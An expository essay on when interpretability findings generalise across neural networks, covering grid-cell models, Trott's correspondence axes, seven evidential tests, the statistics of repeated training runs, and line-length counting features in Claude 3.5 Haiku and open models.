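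Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that path integration does not constrain networks enough to produce grid cells, which is consistent with the contravariance principle. The principle is also a reason for caution about small tasks such as modular addition, because networks may solve an easy task in several ways even if large models converge on harder ones.

### When a finding carries over between models

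*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examines what would justify extending a finding from one language model to others. A trained model results from an architecture, starting weights and a dataset. Researchers study a few models and rarely specify which larger population those models are meant to represent.

Trott lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

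| Axis | The parts correspond if they |
|---|---|
| Functional | Do the same job |
| Developmental | Form at similar points in training |
| Positional | Lie at similar depths in the model |
| Relational | Interact with other parts in similar ways |
| Configurational | Occupy similar regions of weight or activation space |

The claim that two circuits do the same thing strictly requires only functional correspondence. The other axes describe how far the similarity extends. Induction heads, for example, correspond across models in function, development and relations, and roughly in position.

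Trott tested two of the axes on "1-back" heads, which are attention heads that attend mainly to the preceding token. Trott examined nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million weights, at 16 points in training. For each head, Trott measured the average share of attention from each token to the one before it in ten English stories.

In all four model sizes, strong 1-back attention tended to appear around training step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. But in the smallest model, the 1-back heads formed in layer 3 with some random seeds and in layer 4 with others. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their location is not.

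The training curves of different-sized models had an average correlation of 0.95, but this overstates how closely their timing agrees, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The models also shared their training data and basic design, either of which could set the timing.

Larger models reached higher peaks of 1-back attention. This may be partly because Trott measured each model's best head, and larger models have more heads to choose from. Trott acknowledges that the study didn't test what the heads contribute to the models' predictions. The study therefore shows that a pattern of attention recurs, but doesn't establish functional correspondence.

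### Seven tests

Together, these arguments suggest a standard for claims of universality. Trott describes how models can correspond. Schaeffer and colleagues ask modellers to state when a result does and doesn't appear, and to make new predictions. Null models and ablations are established methods. The standard combines all of these into one list and matches the tests to the type of claim, which none of the papers proposes.

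| Test | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| State what the models share, and which models the claim covers | A claim so vague that any result fits |
| Sample models across the choices that could matter | A result specific to one design, target or dataset |
| Report failures | Showing only the runs that worked |
| Beat a null model | Chance, or structure already in the input |
| Remove the supposed cause | Crediting the wrong cause |
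| Test function by ablation | A by-product that the network doesn't use |
| Predict something not used in building the model | Adjusting a model until it fits |

The first four of the seven are enough to claim that a feature recurs across certain models. A claim about why it recurs also needs the fifth, training otherwise identical networks without the supposed cause. For grid cells, this meant removing the velocity input but keeping the readout target. The lattices still appeared, so path integration was not necessary for them.

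To show that models share a mechanism, researchers need to ablate it in each model, and a drop in performance is not enough evidence. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticises studies that find a component with a causal effect but don't specify how it works. Researchers should also state what the component computes and check that removing it causes the errors they would expect if they were right. For example, if band-like units each track position along one direction, silencing the units for a single direction should cause errors mainly along that direction.

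New predictions matter most when a model's designers already knew the result they wanted. Attractor models, for example, predicted that grid cells would keep their firing relationships to one another in different surroundings and states, including sleep, and recordings later confirmed this.

### How much a run of successes shows

Suppose a training setup produces a feature with probability p in each run. Five runs with different seeds then all succeed with probability p⁵. If p were 0.55, this would happen about 5% of the time. Five successes in five runs therefore support a success rate of only about 55% or more, at 95% confidence. For n successes in n runs, the lower limit is

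0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all successful | Lower limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 97% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a feature appears in at least 95% of runs takes 59 successes in 59 runs. A single failure would raise the number of runs needed.

Mixed results from a few runs are even less informative. With one success in three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1% to 91%. Three runs would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time at the low end of that interval, and at most one success only 2.5% of the time at the high end. Three failures in three runs are also weak evidence, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

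One difference-of-Gaussians setting in the 2022 sweep had this record of one good seed in three. Even the wide interval is misleading for that setting, because it stood out for producing the best result among 1,086 runs. Researchers who pick a setting because one of its runs succeeded need new seeds to estimate how often it works.

These limits apply only to the setup that the researchers repeated. More seeds can't show what would happen with another architecture. Suppose that half of all runs succeed on average across architectures, but that the success rate varies between architectures with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The variance between architectures is then 0.09, and the average variance between seeds of one architecture is 0.16. A team that can afford 100 runs has a choice:

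| Design | Standard error of the estimated average success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 seeds of one architecture | √(0.09 + 0.16/100) ≈ 0.30 |
| 10 seeds of each of 10 architectures | √(0.09/10 + 0.16/100) ≈ 0.10 |

Adding seeds shrinks only the second term, so even with a million seeds of one architecture, the standard error would still be 30 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to datasets and readout targets.

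The calculation assumes that the team picks architectures at random, but researchers mostly use a few popular designs that have a lot in common. Listing the designs tested is therefore more honest than quoting one success rate for networks in general.

### Line lengths in Claude

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic in October 2025, likens features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to place cells. The paper examines how the model determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens with no indication of their length. To place a line break, it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the usual width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

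Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to different ranges of the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. The researchers compare them to place cells on a one-dimensional track.

As the count rises, the model's average activity follows a curve that lies mostly within six dimensions. Certain attention heads rotate this curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. They then respond when the line is nearly full.

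The study does well on the test of function, because its experiments show that the model uses the count. Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that carry the count and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random dimensions. Removing the count dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In a line with 42 characters, they also replaced the activity for that count with the average activity for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. The experiments don't show that the place-cell-like tuning matters, because they acted on the whole space of count dimensions and other sets of features could describe the same curve.

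The study also passes the test of prediction. The researchers noticed that some counting heads attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list code changes. They predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary text would disrupt the count, and it did. They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same place. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly related to code, substantially disrupted the line-break prediction.

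The team's record on null models is mixed. It used random dimensions as a control for the ablation. It also found similar features with dictionaries (sets of features extracted as in a sparse autoencoder) of different sizes, so the features are unlikely to depend on one choice of size. But the team did not report a comparison with an untrained transformer, which matters because random transformers can also yield interpretable features.

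Gurnee and colleagues clearly stated which model they studied and listed several things they had not worked out, such as how the model combines the widths of earlier lines. They did not sample other models or repeat the training, so they had no failure rate to report. One success in one training run is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%.

An outside team at T-Tech has since looked for the same representation in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families (*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, 2026). A linear estimate from the best layer explained 79–87% of the variance in the character count in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but only 36% in GPT-2. Llama and Gemma also had SAE features that respond to limited ranges of the count.

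The signal was clearest in layer 5 for Llama and Qwen and in layer 11 for Gemma, but in Claude it was already strong after layer 1. In Trott's terms, the models do not correspond in position. T-Tech ran no ablations, so functional correspondence remains untested.

T-Tech's design also leaves some doubt about what the features represent. All its text was wrapped at 150 characters, so the number of characters used in a line determines the number remaining. A feature that seems to count from the start of the line might instead track the distance to the end. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by using widths from 15 to 150.

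Similar curves in two models are also weak evidence of a shared circuit. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its neighbours and repelling the rest. The points formed a rippled curve like the one in Claude. Any model that has to keep many ordered values distinct in a few dimensions may develop such a curve, however it counts. If models that count differently do develop it, that would support weak universality.

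Models may learn to predict line breaks from training on text with fixed line widths, but nobody has yet tested this by removing such text from the training data. T-Tech found that Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of line breaks correctly, while the larger GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7%. The team suspects that the training data explains the gap, but the models differ in other ways too. A better test would train the same small model twice, once with fixed-width text and once without it.

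There is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in roughly the way Gurnee and colleagues describe, and suggestive evidence that other language models do something similar. The link to place cells rests only on the shape of the response curves. Overlapping bump-shaped curves are a common way to represent a continuous quantity (curve detectors in image models use them too), so finding them in both a language model and a hippocampus is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues call the parallels suggestive and the analogies imperfect.

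### Models that can be trained only once

No developer will train its largest model 59 times to measure how often a feature appears, but much of the standard can be met without retraining. Researchers can run ablations and test predictions on a single trained model, and making an untrained copy to use as a null model takes almost no compute. Sampling many models and removing the feature's supposed cause take a lot of compute because both require new training runs.

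Smaller models can replace some of those runs. If training a small model takes a thousandth of the computing power needed for a large one, training 59 seeds takes about 6% as much as one large run, and training another 59 without the supposed cause brings the total to about 12%. Trott recommends public families such as Pythia and OLMo 2 for this, but warns that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because developers build them for particular research or commercial purposes.

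Applying results from small models to a large one requires assuming that size doesn't change the mechanism. Researchers can partly check this assumption by measuring the trend across several small sizes and writing down what it implies for the large model before examining it. They can test another prediction on each new model release, though releases from one developer share too much data and design to count as independent samples.

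Trott argues that even if automated tools could soon find the circuits in every new model, researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike to make sense of the results and measure progress. The objection that such tools would make generalisation unnecessary is partly right for a safety audit, since testing the model itself is more reliable than reasoning from similar models. But tools that search only for mechanisms known from earlier models could miss a new one, as could an auditor who looks for an old model's deception circuit.
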